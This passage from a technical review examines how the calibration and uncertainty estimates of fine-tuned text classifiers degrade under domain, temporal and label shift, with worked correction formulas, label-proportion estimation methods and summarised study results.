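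In BOSS, T5-base's accuracy fell from 90.9% on Amazon reviews to between 47% and 75% on the other three sentiment datasets. In natural language inference, it fell from 89.4% on MNLI to 36.2% on ANLI, an adversarial dataset where guessing among the three classes would give about 33%. Yuan and colleagues picked the datasets partly for their difficulty, so these figures are not a guide to the loss from an ordinary change of domain. Part of such a loss can also come from texts that would be harder for any model, as Calderon and colleagues showed.

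BOSS also shows that progress on the original data may not carry over. On some dataset pairs, accuracy in the new domain barely rose until accuracy on the original data passed a certain level, then climbed quickly. In natural language inference, accuracy in the new domain often fell before it rose. When the new data were toxic comments altered to fool classifiers, the better a model did on the original comments, the worse it did on the altered ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first pick up shortcuts, such as counting the words that two sentences share, and learn the task later.

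*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) likewise argues that some popular pairs of training and test data are outdated. But the BOSS study measured accuracy and similar scores, not calibration, and a large drop in accuracy is the wrong criterion for choosing data pairs to study confidence. That criterion would probably exclude the move from Quora to Twitter, which lowered BERT's accuracy by under 3 points but harmed its calibration more than the move to MNLI did.

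### Calibration across domains in 2026

Recent measurements on fine-tuned encoders consistently show that confidence does not track accuracy when the domain changes. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) used ten datasets of social-media posts in five languages, with each post labelled as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders on one dataset at a time, with three random seeds, and tested them on that dataset and on the others. They used only eight of the datasets with one of the encoders, XLM-EMO, because its earlier training had included data from one of the sources.

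| | Tabularisai, same dataset | Tabularisai, other datasets | XLM-EMO, same dataset | XLM-EMO, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, raw | 0.129 | 0.226 | 0.134 | 0.195 |
| ECE, temperature fitted on the test dataset | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.059 |
| Brier score, raw | 0.305 | 0.527 | 0.308 | 0.443 |

Macro F1 fell by 16.3 points for the tabularisai encoder and by 9.5 for XLM-EMO. A temperature fitted on the original dataset lowered ECE on the other datasets to between 0.10 and 0.12, and so achieved roughly two thirds of the improvement that would have been possible with labels from the new dataset. Temperature scaling worked better here than it did for Desai and Durrett on tweets or HellaSWAG. As with noisy text, this is probably because these encoders were already very overconfident on their original data.

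An ECE of 0.13 on original data is about five times what Desai and Durrett found for BERT. Emotion labels may be harder to predict, and small test sets also add to the difference. One test set had only 163 texts, or about 11 for each of the 15 bins, and bins that small raise the measured ECE by chance. The rise from original to new data is more trustworthy because Piccolo and colleagues compared the models on the same test sets.

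In these results, the best training data for a given test set often came from the same collection in another language. For example, French Facebook posts were the best source for German posts from the same collection, and Spanish tweets were the best source for English ones. Sharing a source and a set of labelling rules apparently made two domains closer than sharing a language did. Training on a different dataset could even be worse than no further training. The public version of XLM-EMO scored 61.6 without further training and 59.6 on average after fine-tuning on another emotion dataset.

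A change of task is harder still. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) tested Crivo, a family of compact encoders with 17 million to 1 billion weights that choose among a list of options. Their ECE was lowest on a collection of 22 datasets, 18 of which had been covered in training. They were overconfident on unseen tasks from another benchmark, and none had a better Brier score there than a model that gives every option the same probability.

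### Distance in years

Splitting data by year lets a tester vary the severity of the shift, which pairs of datasets do not. Topics, vocabulary and usage drift over time, so a tester can train a model on one year and test it on each of the others. In news and research, the correct labels can change too. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) give the example of "neural network attack", a phrase that used to appear mostly in computer security papers but became increasingly common in machine learning. A classifier trained to sort papers by title would have learned to associate the phrase with security, and that rule would gradually have stopped being correct.

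Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) ran the most carefully controlled test on encoders in *Building for Tomorrow*. They used tweets for or against gender equality (2014 to 2019), general tweets labelled positive or negative (2013 to 2020), and Amazon book reviews with one or five stars (2000 to 2018). Each year of a dataset had the same number of texts and the same mix of labels, so differences in size or label mix could not explain a change in the results. For each year, they trained classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and other language models, then averaged the scores over all pairs of training and test years with the same gap.

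The effect of a five-year gap between training and test data depends on the domain. On the gender-equality tweets, BERT's macro F1 fell by more than 10% on data from five years later and by more than 15% on data from five years earlier. Performance declined more slowly on general tweets. On book reviews, it held steady or rose slightly in future years, and some of the best results came at gaps of more than a decade. The five-year results for tweets are the least certain, because a six-year dataset contains only one pair of years that far apart in each direction.

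Vocabulary explains part of the difference. In the tweets, many words appeared or disappeared each year, while the book reviews used a shrinking and more stable vocabulary. Alkhalifa and colleagues divided the number of words shared by the training and test years by the number found only in the test year. This ratio had a correlation with performance of between 0.49 and 0.58 on the three datasets. It can be computed without labels, but it leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained. The tweet labels may also have become less reliable, because they came from hashtags and emojis, whose use can change over time.

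Newer encoders also get worse over time, and a model that is steady on one task may not be on another. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) kept seven or more pretrained encoders fixed, including ModernBERT and DeBERTa-v3, and trained only a small predictor on top. They used all data up to a given year for training and tested on each later period. DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest of all their models at predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. On abstracts of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025, it was among the least steady, losing 6.5 points of AUROC when most other models lost about 3. Small networks trained on RoBERTa's word vectors fitted the reviews more closely than the fixed encoders did, but the performance of most of them fell more as the reviews got newer. Fully fine-tuned encoders might behave more like these networks, but Holzinger and Colletti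 didn't test them.

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% on future data across their whole benchmark, which includes photographs and medical records as well as news headlines and paper titles. They included only datasets with a substantial drop, so this figure too is higher than it would be for randomly chosen tasks.

These studies of change over time measured accuracy, F1, AUROC or squared error, so they don't show whether confidence falls along with performance. The nearest evidence comes from online advertising, where *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested models that predict clicks over gaps of a few days. ECE did not grow with the gap, contrary to the paper's hypothesis. From one starting date, the average ECE rose from 0.0083 to 0.0096 and then fell to 0.0071 and 0.0073, and from another it stayed flat. For the simplest model, a logistic regression,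 moving the training period by one day changed calibration on a fixed test day about as much as switching to a different test day did.

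## What happens when only the mix of labels changes?

When the class proportions change, even a classifier that was perfectly calibrated becomes miscalibrated. The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule, so anyone who knows the new proportions can correct the probabilities without retraining the model. Several methods estimate the new proportions from unlabelled texts, but they all assume that the distribution of texts within each class stays the same.

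### Correcting the probabilities

For a text x and a label y, Bayes' rule gives one equation for the old data and one for the new:

P_old(y | x) = P(x | y) × P_old(y) / P_old(x)

P_new(y | x) = P(x | y) × P_new(y) / P_new(x)

Under label shift, P(x | y) is the same in both, so it cancels when we divide the second equation by the first. P_old(x) and P_new(x) don't depend on the label and only affect the scaling. That leaves

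P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × P_new(y) / P_old(y)

The correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose half of a model's training comments were toxic, and it gives a new comment an 80% probability of being toxic. On a site where only 10% of comments are toxic, we correct for the new mix by multiplying each label's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one. This gives 0.80 × 0.10/0.50 = 0.16 for "toxic" and 0.20 × 0.90/0.50 = 0.36 for "harmless", so the correct probability of "toxic" is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. The predicted label changes from "toxic" to "harmless", because a comment now needs an original probability above 90% for "toxic" to be more likely.

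The same correction adds ln(P_new(y)/P_old(y)) to the raw score of each class, here −1.61 for "toxic" and +0.59 for "harmless". Temperature scaling can't do this because it only divides all the scores by the same number. It leaves a 50% probability of "toxic" at 50% at any temperature, but on this site that probability should fall to 10%.

The error also depends on the original probability. In an example from Roitman (2026), *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, the share of unsafe posts rises from 20% to 35%. A predicted probability of 20% should then be 35%, 40% should be 59%, 60% should be 76%, and 80% should be 90%. The guide's table calls the new values observed rates, but they match the formula to two decimals, so the example is constructed, not measured. Roitman also writes that a model's ECE may rise from 3% to 15% while its accuracy stays at 90%, but cites no experiment.

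Near-certain predictions need little correction. If the share of toxic examples falls from 50% to 10%, the correction lowers a predicted toxicity probability of 99% to 92%, and one of 99.9% to 99.1%.

Sometimes developers cause the shift on purpose. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that many medical models are trained on data that is more balanced than the data in the clinic. If the real proportions are known, the correction needs no further data. If only a range is known, users can still see how much the corrected probability varies across it. If between 5% and 20% of comments are toxic, the probability that the comment above is toxic ranges from 17% to 50%.

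### Accuracy can move either way, and ECE can miss the damage

Let q be the toxic share. Recall is the share of a class that the model labels correctly, and under label shift it stays fixed for each class:

accuracy = q × recall on toxic texts + (1 − q) × recall on harmless texts

A model with a recall of 90% on toxic texts and 70% on harmless ones is 80% accurate if half of the texts are toxic. Its accuracy falls to 72% if 10% are toxic and rises to 88% if 90% are. The model hasn't changed, which is why Flores and colleagues warn against comparing accuracies measured at different class proportions.

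Calibration can fail without any change in accuracy or ECE. Suppose a calibrated model gives every text either an 80% or a 20% probability of being toxic, and half of the texts are toxic. It then gives the higher probability to 80% of the toxic texts and 20% of the harmless ones.

| | Texts scored 80% toxic | Texts scored 20% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all texts when half are toxic | 50% | 50% |
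| Actually toxic | 80% | 20% |
| Share of all texts when 10% are toxic | 26% | 74% |
| Actually toxic | 31% | 3% |

In both mixes, the model has 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But in the second mix, only 31% of its "toxic" labels are right, compared with 97% of its "harmless" labels. The model's overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the second cancel out because ECE puts all the answers in one bin. Class-wise ECE measures each class separately and rises from 0 to 0.26. The Brier score stays at 0.16, although the corrected probabilities would lower it to 0.07.

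After the correction, the model labels every text "harmless" and is 90% accurate. A moderator who wants to find toxic comments should therefore use the corrected probabilities with a threshold below 50%.

### Estimating the new proportions without labels

The share of texts that the model labels toxic is a biased estimate of the true share. In the example it is 26%, when only 10% of the texts are toxic. One remedy uses the model's known error rates. Lipton and colleagues popularised it in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. With two classes it works as follows:

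1. On labelled held-out data, measure how often the model labels toxic texts toxic (80%) and harmless texts toxic (20%).
2. On the new, unlabelled texts, count how often it predicts "toxic" (26%).
3. Solve 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.26, which gives q = 0.06/0.6 = 10%.

With more than two classes, the error rates form a confusion matrix, which the user inverts to solve one equation per class. The method needs only the predicted labels, so it works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. But the model must be reasonably accurate, because step 3 divides by the difference between the two rates. With 1,000 new texts, the standard error of q is about 2 percentage points in the example, but it would be about 16 points if the rates were 55% and 45%. Chance can also push an estimate below zero, and Lipton and colleagues then set it to zero. A later variant, regularised learning under label shift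 (RLLS), adds a penalty that makes the estimates more stable.

The second method is expectation maximisation (EM), which Saerens and colleagues applied to this problem in 2002. It alternates between correcting the probabilities for an assumed toxic share and averaging the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate of that share. In the example, 26% of the new texts have a score of 80% and 74% have a score of 20%:

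| Round | Assumed toxic share | 80% becomes | 20% becomes | Average, used in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 68.9% | 12.1% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 59.5% | 8.4% | 21.7% |
| 4 | 21.7% | 52.6% | 6.5% | 18.5% |
| Limit | 10.0% | 30.8% | 2.7% | 10.0% |

The estimate stops changing at 10%, where the average corrected probability equals the assumed share. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) prove in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the likelihood EM maximises is concave, so EM can't get stuck at an inferior local optimum.

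### Why expectation maximisation needs calibrated inputs

EM estimates the class shares from the model's probabilities, so errors in those probabilities carry over into the estimate. Suppose the model in the example is overconfident and gives the same texts 95% and 5% instead of 80% and 20%. EM then estimates a toxic share of 23%, and the correction lowers 95% to 85%, when the true figure for those texts is 31%. If the model is underconfident and gives 65% and 35%, EM estimates a toxic share of zero.

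The confusion matrix method still estimates the share as 10% in both cases, because the predicted labels haven't changed. But adjusting the overconfident model's probabilities for the correct share would only lower a 95% prediction to 68%, so the probabilities need calibrating whichever method the user chooses to estimate the share.

Temperature scaling on held-out data is the obvious first step, but Alexandari and colleagues found on images that it often leaves a systematic bias. The average probability of a class then differs from the class's actual share. If a model gives "toxic" an average probability of 60% on data that are half toxic, EM moves away from 50% in its first round even when nothing has shifted. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds one constant per class:

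pₖ = exp(zₖ/T + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T + bⱼ)

Users fit T and the bias terms bₖ together by minimizing log loss on the labelled held-out data. They then average the calibrated probabilities over the same data and give EM these averages as the old class proportions. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, when there is no shift, EM returns to its starting proportions only if those proportions equal the model's average predictions. When the researchers used the actual label frequencies and left out the bias terms, EM worked poorly and sometimes made the probabilities worse. With the bias terms, it outperformed the confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, everyday objects and eye scans.

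The effect of miscalibration depends on the task. Iqbal and colleagues simulated a fairly accurate model with 150 classes and measured the distance between the estimated and true class proportions (half the sum of the absolute differences). The distance was 0.069 with either calibrated or overconfident probabilities, 0.093 with underconfident ones, and 0.355 without any estimation.

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) propose a method with a weaker requirement. It first counts the predicted labels of the texts the model is most confident about. It then goes through the rest from most to least confident, correcting each prediction for the label proportions counted so far and adding the resulting label to the count. Only the top label after each correction has to be right. The method beat EM on two image datasets, but they didn't test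 it on text.

### Label shift in a fine-tuned encoder

Iqbal and colleagues tested DeBERTa-v3-large, a BERT-style encoder, on five text datasets. Two contain requests to voice assistants, with 150 and 64 intents. The other three contain financial news sentences with three sentiments, social-media posts in three classes including hate speech, and questions with six types of answer. For the assistant requests, the model chose from only about 20 options, which always included the right one.

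The researchers drew 200 random class mixes from a Dirichlet distribution at each severity. The table shows the average increase in ECE, in percentage points, compared with an unshifted control. The word-count model is a logistic regression on single words and word pairs.

| Dataset | DeBERTa, moderate shift (α = 1) | DeBERTa, strong shift (α = 0.1) | Word-count model, moderate | Word-count model, strong |
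|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 150 intents | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Assistant, 64 intents | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.4 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hate speech | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +3.3 |
| Question type | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.4 |

DeBERTa's ECE never grew by more than 1 point on average, far less than BERT's did under typos or in a new domain. One reason is that DeBERTa was about 98% accurate on two of the datasets, and confident, correct answers need little correction. Another is that the effect of the bad mixes is diluted when results are averaged over random mixes. For financial sentiment, Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that DeBERTa answered about 80% of the texts, and 7.9% of those answers were wrong. Moderate shift didn't change that error rate on average, but the worst of the 200 mixes raised it by 5.9 points.

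Iqbal and colleagues may also have missed part of the damage. They computed ordinary ECE but not the class-wise version, so errors could cancel as they do in the toxic-comment example.

The next table gives DeBERTa's ECE under moderate shift after each correction. Every correction except the last uses only the original data and unlabelled shifted texts.

| Dataset | None | Temperature scaling | EM | Bias-corrected scaling, then EM | True new proportions |
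|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 150 intents | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Assistant, 64 intents | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.114 | 0.056 | 0.108 | 0.058 | 0.103 |
| Hate speech | 0.140 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.037 | 0.097 |
| Question type | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.023 |

On four of the five datasets, ordinary temperature scaling lowered ECE more than adjusting for the true new class proportions did. Most of DeBERTa's calibration error was evidently there before the shift, and adjusting for the class mix can't remove it. On hate speech, the earlier error and the error from the shift were both large enough that the combined method did clearly best. On the dataset with 64 intents, the combined method did slightly worse than no correction, perhaps because it had to fit 64 constants to 1,076 held-out texts, or about 17 per class.

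The study also supports using average predictions as the old proportions. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options without training on the task, had an ECE of 0.107 on financial sentiment under moderate shift. Starting EM from Jev's average predictions lowered the ECE to 0.089, while starting from the true class proportions of the training data raised it to 0.172. Jev gave the neutral class an average probability of only 41%, although almost 60% of the held-out sentences were neutral. When EM started from the true proportions, it counted this bias as a shift in the class proportions.

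### Estimating calibration error without labels

The estimated proportions can also show how badly calibrated a model has become. In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) work out how often predictions made with a given probability should be correct under the new mix of labels.

In the toxic-comment example, 40% of the original texts are toxic and have a score of 80%. The toxic share has fallen to a fifth of its old value, so such texts should make up 8% of the new data. In total, 26% of the new texts have a score of 80%, so the estimated toxic rate among them is 8/26, or 31%. Comparing this estimate with the predicted 80% shows the miscalibration without requiring any labels for the new data.

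Popordanoska and colleagues tested the effect of a changed label mix on Amazon reviews with one to five stars. The original reviews were spread very unevenly across the ratings, while the shifted set had fewer than 3,000 reviews, with the same number for each rating. They measured class-wise calibration error using squared gaps and multiplied it by 100, so their values aren't on the same scale as ECE.

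| Model | Accuracy, original → balanced | Calibration error, original → balanced | Estimate for balanced data, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.0% → 53.5% | 0.29 → 1.25 | 1.06 |
| RoBERTa | 74.1% → 56.3% | 0.92 → 2.27 | 2.02 |
| DistilBERT | 71.2% → 55.0% | 2.37 → 4.37 | 4.41 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 73.1% → 57.0% | 1.71 → 3.50 | 3.36 |

On balanced data, accuracy is the average of the recalls for the five ratings, so a drop of 16 to 20 points means the models were much worse at recognising the rarer ratings than the common ones. BERT's calibration error more than quadrupled, and the other models' roughly doubled. Performance degraded far more than Iqbal and colleagues found, though the data, the shift and the measure all differ.

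The estimates in the table use RLLS for the new label proportions, and the largest error is 15%, for BERT. EM with bias-corrected scaling did about as well as RLLS for RoBERTa, but its estimate for BERT was 4.03, more than three times the true value. The strong results of this combination on images therefore may not carry over to text.

### When the texts within a class change

Both text studies created their shifts by resampling a fixed test set, so the kind of text within each class did not change. For this reason, Iqbal and colleagues call their results an optimistic case for the correction. If the texts within a class also change, the correction can make the probabilities worse.

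Suppose that half of the comments are still toxic, but their writers have started using coded language. The model now labels only 40% of toxic comments toxic instead of 80%, and still mislabels 20% of harmless ones. It therefore labels 30% of all comments toxic. Both the confusion matrix and EM conclude that the toxic share has fallen to 17%, and the correction lowers every probability of "toxic":

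| | Original probability | "Corrected" probability | Actually toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled toxic | 80% | 44% | 67% |
| Comments labelled harmless | 20% | 5% | 43% |

The original probabilities were off by 13 and 23 points. After the correction, they are off by 22 and 38.

Such changes appear to happen in real text. BERT did worse on later years of Alkhalifa and colleagues' gender-equality tweets, even though the mix of labels was the same every year. Either the tweets within each class had changed or their labels had become less reliable, and the correction can't handle either problem.

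A new class also breaks the assumption, and the correction can't account for it because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. In another simulation by Iqbal and colleagues, the right answer was missing from the options for 20% of the texts. The distance between the estimated and true proportions rose from 0.068 to 0.109.

Users can partly check without labels whether only the mix has changed. Suppose that on held-out data, 70% of toxic texts get a high score, 20% a medium score and 10% a low score, while for harmless texts the shares are 10%, 20% and 70%. Any mix of the two classes would then give 20% of texts a medium score. If 35% of the new texts get a medium score, something other than the mix has changed. But passing this check is only weak evidence that nothing else has changed, since toxic comments in coded language may get the same scores as harmless ones.

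A small labelled sample gives a more direct test. If the model's recall on toxic texts is still 80%, an estimate from 50 newly labelled toxic texts will have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a drop to 40% would be easy to detect.

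## Which uncertainty scores still pick out the wrong answers?

A badly calibrated classifier is still useful if its wrong answers get the highest uncertainty, because users can reject those answers or pass them to a person. After a shift, the maximum probability is the safest of the scores computed from a classifier's probabilities, preferably averaged over several predictions. Scores that use only the disagreement between predictions can do much worse. On texts designed to fool the model, more elaborate scores have rarely beaten plain maximum probability.

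### Scores from one prediction

Three scores need only one set of probabilities:

- **Maximum probability** is the model's confidence. A low value means high uncertainty.
- **Margin** is the difference between the two largest probabilities. A small margin means high uncertainty.
- **Entropy** is high if the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes.

With two classes, maximum probability, margin and entropy all rank texts in the same order, because each depends only on how far the larger probability is above 50%. With three classes they can disagree. If one text gets 50%, 49% and 1%, and another gets 50%, 25% and 25%, their maximum probabilities are equal. The first text is more uncertain by margin (1 point against 25), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.04 against 0.74).

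If the probabilities were exactly right, both answers would be wrong half the time, and no score could rank errors better than maximum probability. Other scores can do better only where the probabilities are wrong, as they often are after a shift.

A fourth score, the Dempster-Shafer metric, is K / (K + Σₖ exp(zₖ)), where K is the number of classes and zₖ is the raw score for class k before the softmax. It keeps information that the softmax discards. The film review from the first section had raw scores of 3, 1 and −1, which give a Dempster-Shafer value of 0.11. Raw scores of 0, −2 and −4 give the same softmax probabilities but a Dempster-Shafer value of 0.72.

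### Scores from several predictions

An ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout produces several sets of probabilities for each text. Users can average them and apply any of the scores above to the average, or they can measure how much the predictions disagree. One measure of disagreement is the variance of each class's probability across the predictions, averaged over the classes. Another is mutual information:

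mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the single predictions

The table works this out for three texts and two classes.

| Predictions of the ensemble members | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 99/1, half 1/99 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
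| All 99/1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

An ensemble's average prediction can be 50/50 because every member predicts 50/50, which suggests that the text is ambiguous, or because the members split evenly between opposite answers, which suggests that the training data did not settle the answer. The entropy of the average is the same in both cases. Mutual information separates them, but it gives the ambiguous text the same score as a text on which every member is 99% confident in the same answer. If the 50/50 probabilities are right, half of the answers to ambiguous texts are wrong, and mutual information doesn't flag them.

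If all the members give 99% to the wrong class, every uncertainty score in the table is low, and no other score computed from the predictions can pick out that error.

The choice between variance and mutual information matters little in practice. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation of the predicted probability, using genomic data rather than text. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of example pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was between 0.85 and 0.98, so the two scores agreed on the order of at least 92% of pairs.

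### Recognising shifted text and recognising errors

An uncertainty score can get better at telling shifted texts from original ones while getting worse at finding the errors among them. Ulmer and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest example. They trained several kinds of BERT and LSTM models on English, Danish and Finnish. In Danish, the models labelled names in news texts and then in tweets. In Finnish, they labelled parts of speech, with hospital records, forum posts, tweets and poetry as the shifted texts.

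For each token, Ulmer and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty with its loss, which is high when the model gave the correct label a low probability. A useful uncertainty score should have a high rank correlation (tau) with the loss. They also used AUROC to measure how well uncertainty alone separates original from shifted data. The table includes two BERT variants, one that uses Monte Carlo dropout and one that uses DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), which adds a density model of BERT's internal features.

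| Language | Model | Tau, original data | Tau, shifted data | AUROC, original against shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | LSTM | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| | LSTM ensemble | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| | BERT with DDU | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| | BERT with dropout | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Finnish | LSTM | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| | LSTM ensemble | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| | BERT with DDU | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
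| | BERT with dropout | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.56 means that uncertainty and loss rank 78% of token pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.25 means they agree on about 63%, compared with 50% by chance. BERT with DDU therefore lost more than half of its ranking ability on Danish tweets, yet it distinguished tweets from news far better than the LSTM, which did no better than guessing.

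Both results are possible because AUROC compares the two datasets with each other, while tau compares tokens within one dataset. Two made-up models show the difference:

| Uncertainty given to | Original, right | Original, wrong | Shifted, right | Shifted, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |

Model A is more uncertain about every shifted text than about any original text, so it separates the datasets perfectly, but its uncertainty on shifted texts doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Model B's uncertainty identifies every error in both datasets, but it can't separate the datasets if errors are equally common in both. Even if accuracy falls from 95% on the original texts to 85% on the shifted ones, Model B's AUROC for separating them is only 0.55. A high AUROC here requires a model to be less certain even about the shifted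 texts it gets right.

The Danish BERT models resemble Model A, and the LSTM resembles Model B. The LSTM's accuracy fell by only about 1 point on tweets, so a score that predicts errors well would not be expected to separate tweets from news by much.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The Danish shifted set had only 109 tweets, and in Finnish the LSTM's tau fell almost as much as BERT's. Each figure is also the best result over several uncertainty scores, so the tau and the AUROC for one model may come from different scores. Part of the correlation between uncertainty and loss is automatic, because the loss on a right answer is the negative logarithm of the maximum probability.

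Ulmer and colleagues found that no score was best everywhere, and that different scores from the same model often performed similarly. In the sentences they examined closely, mutual information was low, so the models' total uncertainty came mostly from apparent ambiguity rather than from disagreement among each model's predictions.

### More training data can make the ranking worse

Ulmer and colleagues also trained the Danish models on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 sentences. More data improved BERT's labels and its ability to tell news from tweets. But on tweets, uncertainty correlated most strongly with loss for the BERT model trained on the least data. They suggest that longer fine-tuning makes the model lose features that would have made it uncertain about unfamiliar text, though they did not test this.

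The effect was smaller on the other datasets. It still matters to anyone choosing between models by their results on original data, because the model that scores higher there may be the one whose uncertainty is a worse guide to its errors after a shift.

### One threshold for two domains

Most users receive a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar texts and apply one threshold to all of them. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested this case in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions answered by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. They trained BERT on SQuAD, then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, such as questions about news articles or trivia. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those in the other datasets.

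Kamath and colleagues compared maximum probability with two dropout scores, each computed from 30 predictions, and with a trained error predictor. The error predictor is a small separate model, a random forest, that estimates whether BERT's answer is right. Its inputs are the passage length, the answer length and BERT's five largest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 held-out SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from a second dataset, which was always different from the one used in the test.

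The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of the answers right. The last column shows how much each method improves on a random ordering of the questions, as a share of the improvement from a perfect ordering. It was calculated from their results using the area under the risk-coverage curve.

| Score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy | Share of possible improvement |
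|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 48.2% | 21.1% | 64% |
| Variance over dropout predictions | 24.5% | 15.4% | 39% |
| Average probability over dropout predictions | 57.5% | 29.6% | 71% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 68% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% | 71% |
| The same error predictor with dropout inputs | 60.0% | 35.0% | 75% |
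| Perfect order | 74.9% | 66.6% | 100% |

Maximum probability did worse than it could have because the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy in different domains. At a confidence of 60%, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time in other domains. With a single threshold, it therefore answered too many unfamiliar questions and too few familiar ones. At 80% accuracy, the error predictor and maximum probability answered about the same number of questions from other domains, but the error predictor answered roughly 650 more from SQuAD.

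When the test questions all came from SQuAD, or all from another dataset, the error predictor had almost no advantage over maximum probability, which still ranked the answers well within each group.

BERT's probabilities were the error predictor's most important input. Removing them lowered the share of questions answered at 80% accuracy from 56% to 25%. Removing passage length lowered the share to 52%, probably because length helps identify the domain. Examples from a similar domain helped most. For two datasets whose passages were web snippets, examples from each improved results on the other.

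Declining every question that looked unfamiliar worked poorly. When a model with the same inputs was trained to recognise whether a question came from SQuAD, and was used to decide which questions to decline, BERT could answer only 38% of questions at 80% accuracy. The model rejected many unfamiliar questions that BERT would have answered correctly.

In one pair of datasets, 62% of the confident answers marked wrong that the researchers examined were valid alternatives or differed slightly from the reference answer in where they began or ended. The percentages in the table assume that the user has found the right threshold, which requires labelled examples of the mixture.

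### Do elaborate scores beat maximum probability?

*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022), the broadest comparison on BERT, reports discouraging results. It uses 17 datasets for inference, duplicate detection and question answering. Each model was tested on original data, shifted data, and adversarial data that exploit a model's shortcuts, such as sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning.

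Each cell in the table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, in percent, for three methods: maximum probability, dropout with 30 predictions, and an error predictor. The area is the average error rate over all coverages, so lower is better.

| Training data | Original data | Shifted data | Adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicates) | 2.0 / 1.8 / 2.0 | 31.7 / 23.6 / 31.1 | 60.9 / 62.5 / 61.2 |
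| MRPC (duplicates) | 6.1 / 5.4 / 6.2 | 40.5 / 38.2 / 39.8 | 63.9 / 65.6 / 65.0 |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.8 / 2.5 / 2.6 | 23.3 / 23.8 / 22.5 | 32.4 / 32.5 / 33.0 |
| MNLI (inference) | 5.5 / 4.9 / 5.2 | 16.5 / 16.2 / 14.2 | 28.4 / 29.2 / 29.6 |
| DNLI (inference in dialogue) | 7.4 / 6.7 / 3.9 | 53.6 / 53.7 / 52.4 | 51.9 / 53.2 / 52.9 |
| SQuAD (questions) | 6.7 / 6.0 / 6.2 | 46.7 / 44.4 / 45.9 | 33.7 / 33.1 / 33.3 |

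Dropout beat maximum probability on original data in all six rows, on shifted data in four, and on adversarial data in one. Its only large gain was for QQP on shifted data. The error predictor beat maximum probability on shifted data in every row, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, but was worse on adversarial data in five of the six. Varshney and colleagues conclude that no method consistently and considerably outperforms maximum probability.

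The area grows when accuracy falls as well as when ranking gets worse, so the increase from left to right doesn't measure the loss of ranking ability. Dropout can change the predicted labels, so part of its gain may come from higher accuracy. Kamath and colleagues kept the same answers for every score, so in their test the gain came from ranking alone.

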